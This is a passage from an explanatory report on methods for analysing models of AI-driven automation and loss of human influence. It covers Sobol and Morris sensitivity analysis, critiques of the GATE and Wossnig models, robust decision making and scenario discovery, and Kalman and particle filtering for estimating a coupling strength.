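Varying one input at a time misses more of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, represent the possible values of ten inputs as a ten-dimensional cube. Every point the method can reach lies inside a sphere that touches the cube's faces but fills only 0.25% of the cube. They suggest that modellers keep using the method partly because models crash more often when several inputs change at once, and partly because a full analysis may reveal an embarrassingly wide range of results. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, found the same habit in over 100 articles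 on the value of being able to delay or change an investment.

The comparison with a sphere shows how many combinations the method leaves out, not how wrong its answer is. Changing one input at a time gives the right answer for a linear model, but amplification is far from linear when the loop gain is close to 1.

### Sobol indices

A global method varies all the inputs at once. The most common one, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divides up the variance of the output Y. Each input Xᵢ gets two indices:

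first-order index: Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

total index: Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The first-order index is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone discovered the true value of Xᵢ. To calculate it, the researcher fixes Xᵢ, averages the output over all the other inputs, and records how much that average varies between values of Xᵢ. For the total index, the researcher fixes everything except Xᵢ and records how much the output still varies. This also counts the effects that Xᵢ has only in combination with other inputs. If the total index is close to zero, the researcher can set Xᵢ to any plausible value. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) explains that the two indices are equal only if the effect of Xᵢ simply adds to the effects of the other inputs.

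The first-order and total indices differ most when inputs matter only together. If Y = X₁ × X₂ and both inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, the average of Y is zero for any fixed X₁, because X₂ is as often negative as positive. Since this average doesn't vary with X₁, the first-order index of X₁ is 0. But once X₂ is fixed, all the remaining variation in Y comes from X₁. This remaining variance averages 1/9, the full variance of Y, so the total index of X₁ is 1. The same holds for X₂. A modeller who started at X₁ = X₂ = 0 and moved one input at a time would see no effect, because Y would stay at zero.

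Indices also depend on the ranges of the inputs. In the three-system example, a shared loss grows at a rate of 2k − r once the push stops. With the ranges above, 2k and r each vary over a span of 0.06, so each accounts for half of the variance in the growth rate. Narrowing the range of r to 0.085–0.115 raises k's share to 80%, while widening it to 0.04–0.16 lowers k's share to 20%. The ranking of the two parameters reverses in this example, although *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) suggests that the relative importance of inputs may be more stable than the indices themselves.

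The usual way of calculating the indices also assumes that the inputs are independent. That may be wrong for social couplings, since a country with weak courts might have both a strong coupling and a slow recovery. Kozlova and Yeomans cite newer methods that can handle dependent inputs.

### Screening a model with many inputs

Estimating Sobol indices takes many model runs. A common design for 30 inputs and 1,000 starting points takes 32,000. If each run is slow, a modeller can first use the statistician Max Morris's 1991 method, which takes fewer runs, to find the inputs that hardly matter.

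The modeller picks a random starting point, changes one input by a fixed step, and divides the change in the output by the size of the step. The modeller then changes a second input without resetting the first, and continues until every input has changed once. Each path takes one more run than there are inputs, so 20 paths through a model with 30 inputs take 620 runs.

The average size of an input's effects, ignoring their signs, shows how much it matters. If the effects vary a lot between paths, the input either has a nonlinear effect or interacts with others, but the method does not distinguish between the two. In the product example, the effect of raising X₁ equals the current value of X₂. These effects average zero, but their average size is 0.5, so the method detects the influence of X₁ even though its first-order Sobol index is zero. Unlike Sobol indices, the results do not measure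 the share of the uncertainty each input causes.

### When some runs diverge

Variance-based indices are unreliable if some runs diverge. Above a loop gain of 1, the formula for amplification gives a meaningless negative number. Even if those runs are discarded, the variance is infinite, because amplification rises so steeply as loop gain approaches 1. It is 100 at a loop gain of 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. An index computed from a finite number of runs therefore depends on how close the closest run happened to come to 1, and adding more runs doesn't make it converge.

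Discarding simulation runs can also remove the cases that matter most. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) simulated an automating economy 500 times, kept only the runs in which wages and the labour share had settled, and then ranked the parameters by their influence on both. That ranking can't show which parameters prevent wages and the labour share from settling.

The distortion can occur even if every run stays finite. In *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model* (2024), wind speed had a far higher Sobol index than humidity because high winds produced a few extreme results. Three other measures compared the whole distribution of results instead of its variance, and humidity ranked first on two of them.

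A modeller can avoid infinite variance by choosing an output that stays finite, such as the loss after 40 years. They can also sort the runs by outcome and compare the inputs in each group, a method often called Monte Carlo filtering. *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (2018) traces this method to work by Spear and Hornberger in 1980.

With the ranges in the table above, k averages 0.042 in the runs where losses run away and 0.029 in the others. For r, the averages are 0.077 and 0.101. The largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions, a standard measure of difference that ranges from 0 to 1, is about 0.74 for both k and r. The push from automation, s, would have the same distribution in both groups, because in this model it affects how large the losses are but not whether they settle. A researcher who wanted to know only whether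 losses would run away could therefore ignore s.

Filtering can also miss inputs that matter only in combination. If a researcher splits the samples from the product example by the sign of Y, X₁ and X₂ each have the same distribution in both groups. The pattern shows up only when the two inputs are plotted together.

### GATE

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) presents Epoch AI's model of how automation and economic growth reinforce each other. Its AI development module converts spending on chips and research into effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The automation module uses effective compute to calculate the share of tasks that AI can do and how much work it does on them. The macroeconomic module combines AI, human labour and capital to produce output, part of which pays for more AI. An imaginary planner chooses the investments that maximise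 the value of people's consumption over time.

The model has more than 30 inputs, some with enormous ranges. For instance, training an AI that can do every task could take anywhere from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ operations. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge "very limited empirical evidence to anchor the calibration of many key parameters", including how well one task can substitute for another. They encourage other researchers to test the model's sensitivity.

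They mark three parameters for extra caution:

- the substitution parameter, ρ, which describes how easily labour on one task can replace labour on another
- the planner's aversion to risk
- the "FLOP gap", which describes how much more computing it takes to automate every task than to automate the easiest remaining ones

This list is based on numerical problems and does not rank the parameters by importance. Extreme values of the first two can stop the program from finding the planner's best choices, and a FLOP gap outside its recommended range makes automation jump or stall.

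The substitution parameter, ρ, also matters economically, for the same reason as in Jones and Tonetti's model. If AI labour were unlimited for a third of tasks, the combined contribution of all labour would rise by 8% at the lowest permitted value of ρ (−5), nearly double at the default (−0.65), and rise more than sevenfold at the highest (−0.2).

A Sobol analysis of GATE would have to separate such real effects from calculation errors. Epoch AI warns in its documentation that the model's predictions become unreliable for some parameter values, and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether the results change a lot. That test could mislead near a real threshold, where a small change should have a large effect. GATE also has a more useful check, which solves the problem again with a much simpler investment plan. If the simple plan gives people a better outcome, the original solution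 must be wrong.

The ranges also need checking. For the returns to software research, a table in the paper gives a default of 0.0625 but a range of 0.14 to 1, so an analysis that used the table's range would leave out the default value.

Epoch AI's announcement, *GATE* (2025), recommends treating the model's results as a qualitative description. With the default settings, the planner immediately spends 20% of world output on AI, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. Optional additions make the projections more conservative by allowing for uncertain investors, research whose benefits spread to competitors, and displaced workers who do not find new tasks. In a separate article, Epoch AI reports that with these additions the modelled world economy still grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks. A sensitivity analysis could switch each addition on or off. But every version assumes that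 enough effective compute can eventually automate any task, so varying the inputs would not test that assumption.

### Wossnig's simulation

Wossnig carried out a Sobol analysis. His simulation follows 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world for 600 periods. Every payment by one party is income for another. In the simulation, wealth becomes concentrated because some households earn persistently higher returns than others.

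The analysis varied eight parameters over about 1,150 runs. It used a simpler version of the model without the foreign-owned AI profits that drive his main conclusions about tax, so it could not rank the size of those profits. For wealth inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, it gave these total indices:

| Parameter | Total index |
|---|---|
| Differences in returns between households | 0.61 |
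| How long those differences persist | 0.24 |
| Replacement of households that die | 0.11 |
| Spending out of wealth | 0.07 |
| Tax avoidance | 0.05–0.06 |
| Movement of wealth abroad in response to tax | 0.05–0.06 |

In a separate test, raising the standard deviation of returns from 3 to 7 percentage points increased the wealth share of the richest 1% from 12% to 39%.

Wossnig finds the ranking reassuring because responses to tax are hard to estimate and seem to matter little. But he also reports that the indices are imprecise. Some first-order estimates were slightly negative, which is impossible for a true share of variance. A second analysis of the same size put the indices for the two tax responses nearer 0.13. He describes these indices as an order of magnitude smaller than the 0.61 for differences in returns, but 0.13 is about a fifth of 0.61. The evidence supports his choice of the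 most important parameter much better than it supports the order of the less important ones.

The government's net worth depended almost entirely on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which had a total index of about 1.0. Wossnig calls this the cleanest result in the analysis, but he does not report the ranges over which he varied the parameters. In his model, extra capital can raise output only up to a limit if the elasticity is below 1, so a range that crossed 1 would mix economies that have this limit with economies that don't. The index could also reflect a few extreme runs, because a debt left to compound at the model's interest rate of 2% grows about 145,000-fold in 600 periods. A list of the ranges and a histogram of net worth would show whether either problem occurred.

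The finding about unemployment comes from a separate exercise in which Wossnig changed one parameter at a time. The most important parameter was the pass-through, the fraction of displaced labour that becomes unemployment instead of lower wages. Moving it from 0.10 to 0.50 changed the unemployment rate by more than 20 percentage points. Wossnig says the pass-through also has the least evidence behind it of all the parameters.

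This result is partly built into the model, which calculates unemployment by subtracting new tasks for people from the labour that automation displaces, then multiplying the difference by the pass-through. As in the product example, the two factors interact. In another experiment, unemployment approached half the workforce when the pass-through was high and no new tasks appeared. It settled between 10% and 20% when the pass-through was moderate and enough new tasks appeared to balance the displacement. A global analysis would have measured this interaction.

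Many of Wossnig's results also depend on the model's closure, the set of assumptions that makes its accounts balance. In the model, the economy always produces as much as it can, so mass unemployment can't cause a recession by reducing demand. Investment always equals saving. The government collects part of its wealth tax in shares, valued at what the underlying capital cost, so the tax can't cause a fall in share prices. This helps explain why a 2% wealth tax reduces the Gini coefficient from 0.63 to about 0.15, and Wossnig treats effects of this size as an upper bound.

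Foreign owners eventually hold 70% of the country's capital, but this result also depends on the closure, because without foreign trade they can spend their profits only on domestic assets. If they take all the profits home as goods instead, output settles about 25% to 30% lower. None of the eight parameters in the Sobol analysis represents this choice.

### Links that neither model contains

Neither model includes a feedback loop through politics or culture. GATE's loop runs from investment to automation to output and back to investment. Users can impose a tax or a limit on AI training, but automation never changes government policy. The GATE paper mentions that rules protecting some occupations from automation could be added. Wossnig also sets tax rates from outside the model. He discusses lobbying by AI owners and retaliation by foreign governments but does not model them, and nobody in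 his simulation changes their beliefs about AI.

Both models can therefore help to estimate s, the push on the economy, but neither can rank the couplings between the economy, politics and culture. The models don't include those couplings, so they have no index, however much they matter in the real world.

In Wossnig's analysis, a 10% levy on the value that AI produces in the country reduces foreign ownership of its capital from 69% to 51%, or 1.8 percentage points for each point of the levy. The analysis leaves out the possibility that foreign owners would use their growing wealth to lobby for a lower levy. If they did, and if the effect of the levy is roughly proportional, the loop gain would reach 1 once each extra percentage point of foreign ownership reduced the levy by about 0.56 points. The levy would then tend to collapse after a small initial cut, even if every parameter in the analysis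 kept its central value.

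## How can policies be compared when the probabilities are unknown?

Researchers can run a model under many assumptions and record which ones make each policy succeed or fail. They might find, for example, that one policy works better than another only if the coupling strength k is above 0.05. A government can use that finding even if nobody knows how likely k is to be that high. Researchers developed these methods for deep uncertainty, where people do not know or cannot agree on the right model or the probabilities of its inputs. Under full automation, both the model and the probabilities are uncertain.

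### Exploratory modelling

In *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, Bankes (1993) distinguished two uses of computer models. A consolidative model combines what is known about a system and can stand in for it once tests have confirmed the model's predictions. An exploratory model only shows what follows from a set of assumptions, so researchers run it with many different sets and treat none as the best guess.

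The distinction came out of arguments at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, sceptics at RAND challenged the institute's combat modellers to predict the war before the British fleet arrived. The modellers declined, saying their models gave insight rather than predictions. The sceptics wondered how much a model's insight was worth if nobody trusted its predictions.

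Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, argued that a computer can serve as a "dynamic blackboard". People use a blackboard to work through details they can't hold in their heads, but writing an argument on one doesn't make it persuasive. Similarly, an exploratory model helps a researcher build an argument that others can inspect. The researcher might look for a conclusion that holds in every plausible model, or show that a policy outperforms its rival even under assumptions chosen to favour the rival.

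Bankes also thought that modellers who could not test their predictions tended to add detail instead, which gave only an illusion of realism. He recommended several small models, each designed for a particular question. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) applies the same reasoning to simulations in which language models play the people affected by a policy.

### Two policies for the three-system example

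Suppose a government can afford only one of two policies. Policy A cuts every coupling by 20%, for instance by limiting campaign spending and the concentration of media ownership. Policy B raises the recovery rate r by 0.02, for instance by strengthening courts and unions. A researcher spreads r evenly from 0.05 to 0.15 and k evenly over one of two ranges, then counts the cases in which losses do not run away.

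| Policy | k from 0.02 to 0.08 | k from 0.02 to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 79% |
| A: couplings cut by 20% | 68% | 91% |
| B: recovery raised by 0.02 | 66% | 93% |
| Both | 82% | 99% |

Policy A is better with the wide range and policy B with the narrow one. A lowers the growth rate of a shared loss, 2k − r, by 0.4k, and B lowers it by 0.02, so the two are equally effective when k is 0.05 and A is more effective when k is higher.

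B succeeds where A fails only if r is below 0.08 and k is between 0.625r and 0.5r + 0.01, so k is always below 0.05 in these cases. A succeeds where B fails only if r is above 0.08 and k is between 0.5r + 0.01 and 0.625r, so k is always above 0.05. Limiting k to at most 0.05 therefore removes every case in which only A works. In the wide range, only A works in 3% of cases and only B works in 0.9%. In the other 96%, both policies succeed or both fail.

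Changing the equation can also change which policy looks better. Suppose r is 0.10 and the coupling starts at 0.03 but rises with losses, as in the comparison with climate damages. Policy A then protects slightly better against an irreversible loss, because it raises the threshold for runaway losses from about 33% to 42%, while policy B raises it to 40%. But a researcher who measured the coupling at 0.03 early on and assumed it was constant would expect B to slow losses more.

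### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes turned exploratory modelling into a procedure called robust decision making. In *Despite Deep Scientific Uncertainty, Long-Term Problems Can Be Tackled* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2006), they start by asking which actions today can best bring about a desirable future, whereas conventional analysts settle the probabilities first and then rank the policies. Lempert (2025) writes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that the aim is better decisions rather than better predictions.

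The procedure has five steps:

1. The people involved agree on what to analyse. They list the uncertain factors outside their control, the policies available, the model that connects them, and the measures of success. In the example, these are k and r, policies A and B, the three equations, and whether losses run away.
2. Analysts run every policy in many possible futures. They often use a Latin hypercube sample, which divides each input's range into equal slices and draws once from each, so that even a modest number of runs covers the whole range.
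3. They search the results for the conditions under which each policy fails.
4. They compare the policies' strengths and weaknesses, often by calculating regret.
5. They use the failures to design better policies, and then repeat the tests.

A policy's regret is the difference between its result and that of the best available policy in the same future. If k is 0.07, A lowers the growth rate of losses by 2.8 percentage points a year and B lowers it by 2, so B's regret is 0.8 points and A's is zero. If k is 0.03, A lowers the rate by only 1.2 points while B still lowers it by 2, so A's regret is 0.8 points. A robust policy has low regret in a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best policy in any of them.

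The improved policies are often adaptive. An adaptive policy specifies what to do now, which indicators to watch, and what to do if they change.

### Scenario discovery

The third step's search for failures is called scenario discovery. Analysts commonly use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. PRIM looks for a range for each of a few inputs such that the combined ranges, called a "box", contain mostly failures.

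The algorithm starts with a box that contains every case. It tries removing a thin slice, perhaps 5% of the cases, from the top or bottom of each input's range, and keeps the cut that leaves the highest share of failures. It repeats this until the box is very small. The cuts are small so that one poor choice does little harm, which is why the method is called patient. The analyst then chooses a box from the sequence using two measures:

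- coverage, the share of all failures that are inside the box
- density, the share of cases inside the box that are failures

The table shows three boxes for policy A with the wide range of k.

| Box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 100% | 32% |
| k above 0.05 and r below 0.11 | 80% | 84% |
| k above 0.06 and r below 0.095 | 47% | 100% |

The last box contains only failures but misses more than half of them. The middle box describes the failures better overall, although the policy succeeds in about a sixth of its cases. PRIM involves a trade-off between coverage and density here because its boxes limit each input separately, while the true boundary depends on the ratio of k to r. If the analyst had included the pre-policy loop gain as an input, a single rule that it exceeds 1.25 would have had perfect coverage and density. Analysts of larger models seldom know the right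 combination of inputs beforehand, so some use statistical methods to look for one before they run PRIM.

*Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), which studies the effect of green urban design on stress, also uses the boxes to decide where to run the model next. This saves computing time but puts more cases in some regions than in others, so coverage and density reflect the choice of runs unless the analyst corrects for it.

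### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people in the southwestern United States. In 2010 seven states and the federal Bureau of Reclamation began a study of whether it could keep doing so until 2060. They combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two scenarios for how managers would operate the reservoirs, which gave 23,508 futures. Some of the flow sequences came from historical records and evidence such as tree rings, and others came from climate models.

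One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. The analysts ran the Bureau's simulation of the river and its 12 reservoirs in every future, then used scenario discovery to identify the conditions in which current management would fail. They found that the lower basin was vulnerable if the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) Such conditions appear in the historical record.

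The study then tested four packages of measures, including conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. A simulated manager checked the levels of two reservoirs and the previous five years' flow, and started the next measure on a list whenever they fell below set thresholds. In futures with declining supply, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5–7.5 billion a year. A package that put more weight on the environment cost $4.75–5.25 billion but left the lake critically low more often.

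Evan Bloom extended the analysis in 2015. Continuing current management had the highest regret in dry futures, while carrying out every measure at once had the highest in wet ones. The adaptive strategies were more balanced, but none was best in every future. Bloom also found that if the chance of a severe decline in supply was about 30%, the measures in the study would probably be insufficient, and the region would need larger changes such as water markets. The states then developed the measures with the least regret.

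The study shows that governments with competing interests can use the method, but it is weaker evidence that the method improves decisions, because nobody knows what the states would have done without it. The planners also had a detailed simulation of a physical system and long records of its behaviour, whereas researchers who study social couplings would have to rely on several rough models, as Bankes recommended.

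### Is even sampling a hidden probability judgement?

Critics object that counting cases implicitly reintroduces probabilities. When a researcher spreads k evenly from 0.02 to 0.08 and reports that policy A succeeds in 68% of cases, that figure is the probability of success if every value in the range is equally likely.

The meaning of "evenly" also depends on how the researcher describes the input. A recovery rate between 0.05 and 0.15 means that a loss lasts between 6.7 and 20 years on average. If the researcher spreads the duration evenly instead of the rate, the sample contains more slow recoveries. With the wide range of k, losses then do not run away in 35% of cases with no policy, 51.6% with A and 51.9% with B. A's two-point lead disappears, although the model and the ranges are the same.

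Counting also ignores how bad each failure is. It gives the same weight to a case with k at 0.051 and r at 0.10, where a shared loss takes about 350 years to double, as to one with k at 0.08 and r at 0.05, where it takes six.

Defenders of the method reply that the count was never meant to settle the choice. Bankes accepted that researchers can try only some of the plausible models and must use judgement to search for the critical ones. A slows losses more when k is above 0.05, however many cases the researcher samples on each side of that value. People can then apply their own probabilities. If r and k are spread evenly within each half of the wide range, the chance that k is below 0.05 must be more than 76% for B to prevent runaway losses more often than A. Two ministers who put that chance at 30% and 60% should both choose A if they care only about preventing runaway losses.

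David Robalino and Lempert took this approach to climate policy in 2000. They generated 1,611 futures that all reproduced the economic history of 1950–2000 but differed by up to a factor of ten in emissions by the middle of the twenty-first century. They then mapped the probabilities under which a carbon tax alone would do better than a tax combined with technology subsidies, and those under which it would do worse. The combination did better for most probabilities, and its regret was small where it did worse. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), Lempert argues that such methods could repair the relationship between experts, decision-makers and the public.

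This reply is convincing about boundaries such as k = 0.05, but not about percentages such as 68%, or about coverage and density, which all depend on the sampling. It also doesn't help with values that the researcher left out. Someone who stopped at k = 0.05 would never learn that A could be better. When scenarios were criticized as arbitrary in a discussion of *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, the respondent called the objection justified but pointed to methods for selecting relevant scenarios. Researchers can use those methods to search the space they have defined, but they still have to justify its limits.

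### Bayesian, imprecise and worst-case decisions

A Bayesian would say that the 76% threshold shows why the government needs a probability. Choosing A for its better chance of preventing runaway losses means acting as if the chance that k is below 0.05 is less than 76%, even if nobody states that probability. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that people whose choices satisfy certain rules of consistency act as if they were maximising expected utility with a single probability distribution. On this view, a government that knows little should use a wide distribution, and should state it so that others can criticise it. A Bayesian would also weigh failures by how bad they are instead of counting them equally.

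Supporters of imprecise probability, such as the statistician Peter Walley, reply that the evidence may be too weak to justify any single distribution, so they use a set of them. If the chance that k is below 0.05 could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, A prevents runaway losses more often under every distribution in the set. If the range extends to 90%, A's advantage runs from +2.1 to −1.1 percentage points, so neither policy is clearly better. They think this indecision accurately reflects the evidence. Robust decision making can also use such sets, but someone still has to choose the limits of each set.

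Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed, requires no probabilities. It selects the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, so people know the minimum they can count on. The philosopher John Rawls thought this reasonable when probabilities are unreliable, the guaranteed minimum is acceptable, and the alternatives could lead to outcomes that people could hardly accept. In the wide range, the worst case is k = 0.08 and r = 0.05, where losses grow by 7.8% a year with A and 9% with B. Maximin therefore selects A, but losses keep growing under both policies, so A does not meet Rawls's condition that the minimum be acceptable.

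Savage also proposed minimising the largest regret, which penalises a policy only for doing worse than an available alternative. The table compares a simple count with this rule and maximin, both applied to the growth rate of losses.

| Rule | k from 0.02 to 0.08 | k from 0.02 to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest cases of runaway losses | A | B |
| Least bad worst case | A | tie |
| Smallest maximum regret | tie | B |

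No rule gives the same answer for both ranges. Maximin and minimax regret do not use probabilities, but they depend on the most extreme values the researcher considers possible, which often have the least evidence behind them.

### Use on AI policy

These methods have been proposed for AI policy more often than they have been applied. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends robust decision making to help governments decide which emergency capabilities to build. Governments would write a broad set of AI scenarios and list the capabilities each one requires. Since they could not afford everything, they would favour capabilities that are useful in many scenarios and cheap protection against the most severe ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends using AI forecasts to structure scenarios instead of designing policy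 around a single predicted date.

*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, an online project proposal, suggests generating tens of thousands of futures and using PRIM to find those in which an organisation's plans fail. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan, for instance, could leave the island's chip factories intact, destroyed or idle, and each result would call for a different response. The author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance, and warned that organisations using the same basic model might all make the same mistakes.

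Some research on AI already does the exploratory part. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (2026) ran its model 5,000 times while varying 35 parameters and two starting conditions, to test whether patterns from selected scenarios held across the whole range. To compare policies, researchers would have to test each policy in the same set of futures and calculate its regret.

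An adaptive AI policy would also need signposts that appear before it is time to act. According to the project proposal, secrecy by governments and companies may keep a signpost hidden until then. For a government choosing between policies A and B, the most useful signpost would be an estimate of k precise enough to show whether it is above or below 0.05.

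## How quickly can new data correct the estimates?

With one noisy indicator reading a year, researchers could need more than a decade to halve their uncertainty about a coupling strength, k. If k itself keeps changing, their uncertainty may never fall that much. A government may therefore have to choose a policy before it can learn whether k is above or below 0.05.

### Forecast, compare, correct

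Weather forecasters repeatedly compare their forecasts with new measurements and correct the model before forecasting again, a procedure called data assimilation. Suchak, Kieu and colleagues (2024), in *Coupling an agent-based model and an ensemble Kalman filter*, credit it with much of the improvement in weather forecasts in recent decades. They add that even a perfectly calibrated simulation drifts from the real system over time because chance events accumulate.

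The simplest version is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It weighs the forecast against the observation according to how uncertain each is:

w = P/(P + R)

new estimate = forecast + w × (observation − forecast)

new variance = (1 − w) × P

P is the variance of the forecast, R is the variance of the measurement error, and w is the Kalman gain. Suppose researchers start with an estimate for k of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and each yearly indicator measures k with an error whose standard deviation is 0.04. The gain is then P/(P + R) = 0.0004/(0.0004 + 0.0016) = 0.2. If the first indicator is 0.08, the estimate rises to 0.056 and its standard deviation falls to 0.018.

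Halving the standard deviation of the estimate of k to 0.01 takes 12 years, or three years if the error of each indicator is only 0.02. If the 12 indicators average 0.07, the estimate reaches 0.065 and the chance that k is above 0.05 is 93%. That would be good evidence for the policy that cuts couplings. But if k is 0.07, r is 0.10 and automation directly adds 0.01 a year to each loss, people who started with no losses would have lost 15% of their influence by the end of the 12 years.

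### Correcting losses and parameters together

No instrument measures k directly, so researchers would measure people's losses and infer k from the errors in their own forecasts, treating it as one more unknown for the filter to estimate.

Suppose people have lost exactly 20% of their influence in all three systems, the push is 0.01 and the recovery rate r is 0.10. With k estimated at 0.05, the forecast loss for next year is 21%. The uncertainty of 0.02 in k makes this forecast uncertain by 0.8 percentage points. If researchers then measure a loss of 22%, with an error of one point, the filter raises its estimate of the loss to 21.4% and its estimate of k to 0.060. It raises k because a higher k would have produced a higher forecast.

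A stronger push would have done so too. If the push is also uncertain by 0.008, the filter attributes part of the surprise to it and raises its estimate of k only to 0.057. k is even harder to estimate when losses are small. If two yearly measurements each have an error of one point, the change between them gives k with an error of about 0.035 when the loss is 20%, but 0.14 when it is 5%.

### A coupling that keeps changing

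These calculations assume that k is constant, but it may change as governments and firms come to need people less. If k moves up or down at random by about 0.01 a year, the variance of its estimate grows by 0.0001 before each new indicator arrives. With an indicator error of 0.04, the standard deviation of the estimate never falls below about 0.019, barely less than the initial 0.02. Halving the error lowers this limit only to about 0.012.

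A filter that ignores the drift would understate the uncertainty. After 12 years, it gives each new indicator a weight of only 6%. If its estimate is 0.04 when k jumps to 0.06, the estimate takes another 16 years, on average, to reach 0.05. Meanwhile, its reported standard deviation falls to 0.007. A filter that allows for drift keeps giving each indicator a weight of about 22% and reaches 0.05 in about three years, but its estimates never become precise. Researchers have to choose how much drift to allow for, and a short record contains little evidence about the right amount.

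### Filters for nonlinear models

The ensemble Kalman filter runs many copies of a simulation with different starting conditions and parameters. The spread of the copies gives the forecast's uncertainty, and the filter uses the correlation between parameters and forecasts to correct each parameter. It moves every copy towards the observation, adding a different random error to the observation for each copy so that the copies do not become too similar.

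These corrections work best when relationships are roughly linear and the copies form a single bell-shaped cluster. In the bistable model with a feedback strength of 2.5, losses settle at 0 or 2, and the threshold between them is 0.5. If half the copies are at 0 and half are at 2, and researchers observe a loss of 1 with an error of 1, both states are equally plausible. But the filter moves the two groups to around 0.5 and 1.5, which leaves the first group on the threshold. The copies can also become too alike for new data to change them much, so researchers artificially widen the spread.

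A particle filter leaves the copies, or particles, where they are and gives more weight to those that assigned the observation a high probability. The researcher usually then duplicates these copies and discards the rest. *Simulating Crowds in Real Time* (2019) calls the particle filter a "brute force" method. In the bistable example, both groups would stay in place with equal weights.

Particle filters fail when almost all the weight ends up on a few copies. If 12 yearly indicators all equal 0.05, a copy with k = 0.09 has about 1/400 of the weight of a copy with k = 0.05. If k later rises to 0.09, the researcher may already have discarded every copy near that value. The problem worsens with more unknowns. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) calls the field too immature for general guidelines, but conjectures that filters work best when researchers observe only aggregate data,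 as is likely for social couplings.

### Tests on simulated societies

Ward, Evans and Malleson (2016), in *Dynamic calibration of agent-based models using data assimilation*, first tested the ensemble Kalman filter on artificial data about people entering and leaving an area. With the correct rates, the filter's estimates of the number of people had a typical error of 3.4, compared with 3.8 for the raw observations. When the filter also had to estimate the two rates, the uncertainty in its estimates shrank, but their accuracy did not necessarily improve, and both rate estimates ended up more than two standard deviations from the true values. Because of the identifiability problem, the filter missed the individual rates but recovered their ratio, which sets the average number of people, to within 2%.

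They then applied the filter to hourly camera counts from a shopping street in Leeds. They used counts from 30 weekdays in 2011 to adjust the parameters of their simulation of workers and shoppers, and counts from another 30 in 2012 to test its forecasts one hour ahead.

| Forecast | Typical error in the hourly count |
|---|---|
| Filter with 10 copies | 1,141 |
| Average for that hour in earlier data | 565 |
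| Filter with 100 copies | 549 |
| Same count as the hour before | 519 |
| Filter with 1,000 copies | 457 |
| Same count as at that time the day before | 436 |
| Same count as at that time the week before | 330 |

Even with 1,000 copies, the filter was less accurate than a forecast that repeated last week's count. Ward and colleagues argue that the comparison is uneven, because last week's count contains historical information that their simulation did not use. Their objection is fair, but a filter for social couplings should still outperform such simple rules before anyone relies on it. The Leeds test also had 720 hourly observations, and a yearly social indicator would take 720 years to provide that many.

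In an earlier version of their simulation, the rules for walking and shopping barely affected the simulated counts, so the data could not constrain those rules. That version also implied that the daily peak would vary by less than 2%, when the real peak varied by about 45%. Better filtering would not have fixed either problem.

Later studies use more realistic simulations but often easier tests. Suchak and colleagues modelled pedestrians in New York's Grand Central Station and found that the ensemble filter made the simulation much more accurate. They set walking speeds from real video, but tested the filter against movements generated by the simulation itself. *Dealing with uncertainty in agent-based models for short-term predictions* (Kieu, Malleson and Heppenstall, 2020) combined calibration with assimilation to improve predictions for a bus route. *Inference in epidemiological agent-based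 models using ensemble-based data assimilation* found that the ensemble method can track a slowly changing parameter in a COVID-19 simulation.

*Score-Based Generative Data Assimilation for Integrating Aggregated Surveillance Data into Agent-Based Models* (Liang, Hauck and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that does not assume a bell curve on artificial epidemics, where the filter received only regional totals. Forecasts for the period after the data ended were better when the filter corrected the parameters as well as the number of infected people. This supports estimating k and the losses together, since a forecast of full automation must extend well beyond the latest data. But the artificial epidemics, like the simulated pedestrians, do not show how the filter would perform if the equations were wrong.

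### What researchers can observe now

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for each system. For the economy, they suggest AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest the share of widely consumed content that AI creates and the prevalence and depth of relationships between people and AI. Their political measures include AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. They also suggest tracking AI's part in lobbying, which would come closest to measuring how strongly one system affects another.

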